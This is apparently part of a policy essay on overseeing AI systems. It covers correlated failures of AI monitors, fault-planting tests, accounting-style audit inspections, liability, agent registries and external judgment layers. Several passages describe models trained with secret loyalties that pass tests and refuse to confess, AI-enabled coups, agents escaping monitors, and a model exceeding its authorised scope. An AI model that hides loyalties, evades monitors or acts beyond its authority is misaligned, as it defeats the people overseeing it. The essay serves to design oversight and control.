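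Different training data should matter more than a different developer, since models presumably learn many of their shared mistakes from shared text. *Three Ceilings* describes research by Kuai and others that traces links between model families to common training texts, similar methods of training good behaviour, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The closer the link between a judge and the model it judged, the more readily the judge approved wrong answers. An overseer that learned from the model it will oversee is therefore a risky choice, even if another company sells it. Goel and colleagues caution that changing the architecture alone may not provide enough variety. A direct test would train two equally capable models on separate data and compare their mistakes, but this would be very expensive for frontier models.

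Giving overseers different evidence is cheaper. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) observes that published designs rarely do this. Its experiment on payment approval used twelve small monitors from four model families and three sources of evidence. Three monitors that read the same forged invoice may all approve it, even if they were trained differently. A monitor that reads the warehouse records instead could notice that the goods never arrived, even if it runs on the same model as the others. Separate evidence protects against a single false document, but it won't correct a reasoning mistake that every monitor makes.

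Overseers could also have different tasks. One might look for actions that nobody authorised, while another checks whether the finished work does what the user asked. There is little evidence that this helps, and an older experiment suggests that superficial differences aren't enough. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Kelly and Avizienis in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, all written by the same person. The project still found 21 related faults. Giving two copies of a model differently worded instructions could easily have the same weakness.

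A company can choose a pair of overseers without knowing which of these differences matters most. It can plant faults, record which ones each overseer misses, and pick the pair with the fewest misses in common, even if neither is the best overseer by itself. The models' ordinary behaviour may also help narrow the choice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated how differently models produce their answers, and used this to predict which pairs would share wrong answers on a set of difficult science questions.

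Tests with planted faults can show that two overseers are reasonably good together, but not that they are nearly perfect. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that two overseers together miss fewer than one fault in 10,000, a company would have to plant about 30,000 faults and have the pair catch every one.

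## Who holds the auditors and the AI branches to account?

Suppose a company plants those 30,000 faults and announces that its two overseers caught every one. Somebody has to check that the faults were realistic and that the company counted honestly. That checker may also be careless or biased, and so needs checking too. Every plan for auditing AI companies or dividing power among AI systems faces this regress.

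The chain of oversight can be long, as it is in American accounting. Accountants check a company's books. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accountants, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB, and Congress oversees the SEC. Voters can replace members of Congress, but few voters read audit reports.

### Three ways to end the regress

Institutions usually stop the chain with mutual checks, publication or a final authority.

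Two institutions can oversee each other instead of both answering to a higher one. American courts, for example, can strike down a law that Congress passes, and Congress can remove a judge. This works only while each is strong enough to resist the other.

Publishing the work of the auditors and AI branches lets anyone check it. A scientist who publishes her data doesn't need an official to approve each calculation, because a rival can redo it. But this only works if readers can understand the published work and act on it.

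Final authority settles who decides, but it doesn't make the decision a good one. Nobody can appeal a supreme court's decision, even when it is wrong, and voters can remove a government without proving that it did anything wrong.

The upper levels of the chain can be much smaller than the lower ones if penalties are high enough. Suppose an auditor can save $200,000 by skipping some tests, and an inspector examines one audit in ten and always notices skipped tests. Any penalty above $2 million means that an auditor who skips the tests loses money on average. The inspector still has to be willing to impose the penalty, so the top of the chain matters even when it examines few audits.

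| Way to end the regress | For external auditors | For auditing AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual checks | A second firm can repeat the work | Another model can repeat the work, but may have the same blind spots |
| Publication | Reports, apart from the redacted passages | Transcripts and results on planted faults, if the operator releases them |
| Final authority | Courts and licensing officials | Only the people who build, run or rely on the AI |

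Auditing AIs are easier to test than human auditors but harder to hold to account, because nobody can fine an AI or end its career. Final authority therefore has to rest with a person, which is why AgentCity leaves verdicts to a human panel and punishes the agents' owners.

### How the accounting board inspects auditors

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors review portions of selected audits, rather than redoing whole audits, and examine the firm's quality controls, according to PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* notes that inspectors choose most audits based on risk and some at random.

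The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the inspectors judged that the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still be correct. Because inspectors favour risky audits, the rate doesn't estimate how common these deficiencies are across all audits.

In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 143 firms and parts of 780 audits. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the results.

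| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including those four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

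Falling rates can't prove that inspection improves audits, because the inspectors produce the rates. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux ran a better test in a 2016 study. Some foreign governments had kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, so he could compare foreign auditors who were subject to inspection with those who weren't, all of them auditing American-listed companies. Those subject to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. This is weaker evidence than Gujarat's random assignment, because countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that inspecting auditors changes how they work.

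### Are the latest results too good?

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts the latest inspection figures for the four largest firms. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, about twice the 8% the board reported. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, and Kramer puts the odds of that happening by luck at 1 in 6,000. Inspectors might instead have chosen easier audits.

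Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he admits this is speculative. A firm can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final version, both in private. The four reports carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 their dates were spread over nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young.

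Some evidence counts against it. The board's acting chair said in September 2025, five months before the current chairman took office, that early results already showed fewer flaws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). Smaller American firms with much less political influence improved too. Canada's regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, down from 34% two years earlier. Worldwide, however, findings rose slightly in 2025, as Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports. American audits have probably improved, though perhaps by less than the figures suggest.

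### An overseer that its own overseer can weaken

The PCAOB's own position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left under pressure that July, and the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026).

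Disciplinary cases fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and penalties halved to around $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) reports that 84% of the PCAOB's 2025 actions came before Williams resigned. The new board is also seeking comment on changes to its inspections and reports, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

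The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, calls his agency's oversight "a crucial check" on the PCAOB's power over audit firms. He has a point, since an unchecked, unelected board would also be a problem. But the same oversight lets a government weaken inspectors who annoy a powerful industry. The PCAOB is already funded mostly by a levy on public companies and brokers, which is close to what reformers want for AI evaluators. The levy didn't protect it, because the SEC approves its budget.

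Publishing inspection reports has worked better. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection of a public company's auditor, which let Kramer notice the odd numbers. Audit committees, the directors who hire auditors, also use the reports to compare firms, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The drafts stay secret, so readers can't tell whether anyone removed a finding. A board that inspected AI evaluators should therefore publish each evaluator's results by name, along with a list of any findings removed between the draft and the final report.

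### A standards board for AI audits

No such board exists for AI. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent one that would keep updating the rules for how auditors work, because one-off standards go out of date. If an AI standard required a model to refuse to help make a virus more contagious, for example, an audit standard would set out how an auditor should test this, which versions of the model to examine and what to report.

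Like Brundage and colleagues, they want audits to cover the whole company, and they would let auditors work inside it under confidentiality agreements. But they would make those agreements public, so that readers know what the auditors may be unable to tell them.

Manheim and colleagues also insist that a company must be able to fail an audit. If an auditor finds that a model will explain how to sabotage a power station, the report should record the failure even if the company retrains the model before release. The retraining may have hidden the ability without removing it, and a company that relied on the auditor to find such an obvious fault probably has others. If a company reports no safety failures of its own before an audit begins, the auditor should treat that as a warning sign.

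METR followed a similar rule when it published its review of Anthropic's uncorrected risk report. But recording every failure gives companies a reason to hide faults from the auditor, so the rule depends on punishing concealment more heavily than failure.

The proposal is less clear about the board's power. Manheim and colleagues write that audits should establish facts and lawmakers should set requirements, but also that standards bodies should define tests a model must pass before its development or release can continue, which somebody would have to enforce. Manheim and colleagues leave open whether the board would accredit auditors or only publish standards. They leave its funding, structure and governance to a coalition of companies, auditors and governments, and accept that a board wouldn't by itself prevent capture by the industry.

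The PCAOB's record suggests that inspecting auditors' work is essential. In 2024, inspectors found serious gaps in 38% of the audits they examined, even though auditors had professional standards to follow.

### Who answers for an auditing AI's mistake?

Suppose an audit firm uses an AI to check the logs of a bank's AI agents. The auditing AI clears a session in which an agent copied customers' account details, and thieves later use the details. The customers could blame the company that built the auditing AI, the audit firm that ran it, or the bank that relied on the result.

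One missed violation doesn't prove that anyone was at fault. If the AI catches 95% of planted violations, it will miss about five in every hundred even when everybody does their job. The audit firm should usually be held responsible first, because it chose the AI and can measure how often it misses violations. The firm is at fault if it never measured that rate, used the AI on a kind of log it hadn't tested, or claimed more certainty than the results supported. The builder should be held responsible if it exaggerated the detection rate or hid a known blind spot, and the bank if it withheld logs or ignored a warning.

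Existing law partly supports this division. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot itself was responsible. In another case, an American court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent, so suppliers may also be liable. Neither case involved an AI's failure to notice something, which is harder to judge than a false statement.

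Developers are uncertain as well. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares, in which the company warns that it may face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". They also report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If the case reaches judgment, a court will have to decide what safeguards are adequate. So far, auditors have had to decide this for themselves.

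The FRONTIER Act proposes to shield verifiers from most lawsuits, which would give them less reason to measure their AI's mistakes unless the official who licenses them demanded it.

Kramer's article contains a small example of good practice. Kramer used Claude for his probability calculations, disclosed this, checked the results and offered to send them to readers, so he is responsible for any errors in them.

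### Registering agents and tracing their authority

A court can't assign responsibility for an AI agent's actions until it knows whose agent it was. Blycha and colleagues call this problem the "legal attribution gap". A person who is penalized for breaking the law can behave differently next time. When an AI agent breaks the law, the penalty falls on a company or an employee who may not have known what the agent was doing, and nothing reliably changes the agent's behavior as a result.

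They propose a remedy called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent registry would link every agent to a person or company accountable for it. Each agent's authority would be set out in both a legal document and code. Before the agent acts, software called a "legal interlock" would check the action against that authority and allow it, refuse it or refer it to someone else. The software would also keep a record.

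In the paper's example, Bob, an agent belonging to the company Globex, sends payment instructions to Alice, an agent at Globex's bank. Today their passwords and access tokens prove only that they may connect. Suppose Globex has authorised Bob to spend up to £50,000 and he tells Alice to pay £80,000. If that limit exists only in a document, Alice can't see it. Under AULA, the interlock would stop or refer the payment, and the record would show who had authorised what. Like Brin's registered kernels, AULA would identify an AI system, but it would also identify who has to pay for the system's mistakes.

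An agent that copies itself would have to register each copy, and cancelling its authority would also cancel theirs. If the registry covered auditing AIs, it could settle many arguments about responsibility by showing which version cleared a suspicious session, who ran it and whether it had authority to approve anything.

It wouldn't show whether the approval was sensible. A spending limit is easy to turn into code, but AULA also uses software to interpret less exact legal terms, and that software can misapply them to a case. Someone would have to audit the interlock, and that auditor would need oversight too. Blycha and colleagues also accept that AULA can't register a copy running on hardware outside the scheme, and that registered parties could only refuse to deal with it. The researchers are running simulations but have no results yet.

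Under the proposal, a state would run the registry instead of AI companies, because nobody should judge their own case. This makes it easier to hold the state accountable for mistakes, but it could also let officials disable a critic's agents. An agent's owner should therefore be able to appeal to a court.

### Should the judge sit outside the company?

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, goes further and argues that a company can't govern its own AI. In his view, a football team that referees its own match isn't refereeing at all. Even if a company's internal monitor were perfect, outsiders would have only the company's word for it. He adds that a system judging itself is bound to have correlated failures.

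Sawaf proposes putting a separate "judgment layer" between an AI system and its users. The layer would receive each request before the system does and each response or action before it takes effect. Someone other than the developer would run the layer, under rules written by governments, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. Anthropic's screening software already checks actions as they happen, but the company writes the rules and can change them, control it would lose under Sawaf's proposal.

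This layer is a good answer to the complaint that outside regulators always act too late. But a company could run internal agents that never pass through it, and a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without it. Sawaf says any governance system must work against every threat, from a harmful chatbot answer to an agent acting on its own. His own proposal may not meet that standard, and because it hasn't been tested in practice, nobody knows how many harmful actions it would stop.

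His argument is strongest on who should make the final decision. An internal monitor can be very good at finding problems, and a company would be foolish not to have one, but the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether that monitor is good enough.

### When one company can retrain every branch

Dividing AI systems into branches does little to separate power if one company controls them all. Suppose a developer uses one model to write rules for its agents, another to enforce those rules and a third to settle disputes. Each model has separate permissions, and none can edit the others. An engineer at the company could still update all three overnight to follow a new instruction, without changing any of those permissions.

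Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of three models run by separate organisations. The chance of corrupting all three is then 0.1%. If one team updates all three models, the attacker only needs to corrupt that team, and the chance of corrupting all three may rise to 10%.

The attacker could be the company's own chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI systems that do the same work could remove the need for their cooperation. The danger grows if the systems openly obey one leader, or if only a few people have access to the most capable ones.

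A secret loyalty is a more hidden danger. A small group could train a model to behave normally but serve the group when it matters. If that model helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. An AI court with such a loyalty might decide thousands of ordinary cases fairly and then approve one illegal order. The AuditBench results suggest that the loyalty would be hard to find through testing, especially if the group had trained the model not to confess.

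Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, audit them for secret loyalties, and tighten security so that a few insiders can't tamper with them. They also want several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems. Training a model to refuse is worth doing, but anyone who can retrain the model can undo that training. Shared access would help other groups resist an attempt to seize power, but it would also enable more people to cause harm.

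A developer could make the separation more real by giving up control of one branch. An outside body could hold the approved version of the AI court, run it on its own computers and refuse any update until an auditor had tested it. The developer would then need that body's agreement to change the court, but could still ignore the court's decisions. The body would therefore also need the power to withdraw something the agents can't work without, such as access to payment systems.

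Human staff are also a check, because they can refuse an order or call a journalist and are harder to retrain than agents. Replacing them with agents is efficient but weakens this check. A company that automates its oversight should keep a few people with enough access to notice what has changed and legal protection if they report it.

### What happens after a bad result?

An auditor can do its job well without changing what a company does. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

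The argument for this is reasonable, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one overtake it. But the new framework also changes what an audit can achieve. If an auditor found Anthropic's safeguards inadequate while a competitor was close behind, the auditor could previously have said that Anthropic had promised to stop. Now Anthropic could continue with the same inadequate safeguards without breaking its word.

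OpenAI provided a more encouraging example in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that the company can act on bad results from its own tests, even when that means giving up a major release.

It is still only one decision, and OpenAI made it voluntarily. Outsiders can't tell how many other worrying results the company decided to accept. A company can also shelve a model's public release but keep using it internally, which only an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop.

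Most bad results will be less dramatic, and accounting has a useful way of dealing with them. When PCAOB inspectors criticise a firm's quality control system, the board keeps the criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. This gives the firm a strong reason to act without an official having to shut anything down. Manheim and colleagues would object that a firm can still hide a failure by fixing it before the deadline. An AI audit board could meet that objection by announcing serious faults as soon as it found them, withholding only the details an attacker could use until the fault was fixed or the deadline had passed.

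Twelve months is too long for AI, since a developer may replace its best model several times in a year. The deadline could depend on the risk, with perhaps a week to fix an agent that escapes its monitor and three months to fix poor record-keeping. The company and the auditor should agree before the audit begins on these deadlines and on what the company will switch off if it misses one. After a bad result, the company will have a release date to protect and a strong incentive to argue for an exception.
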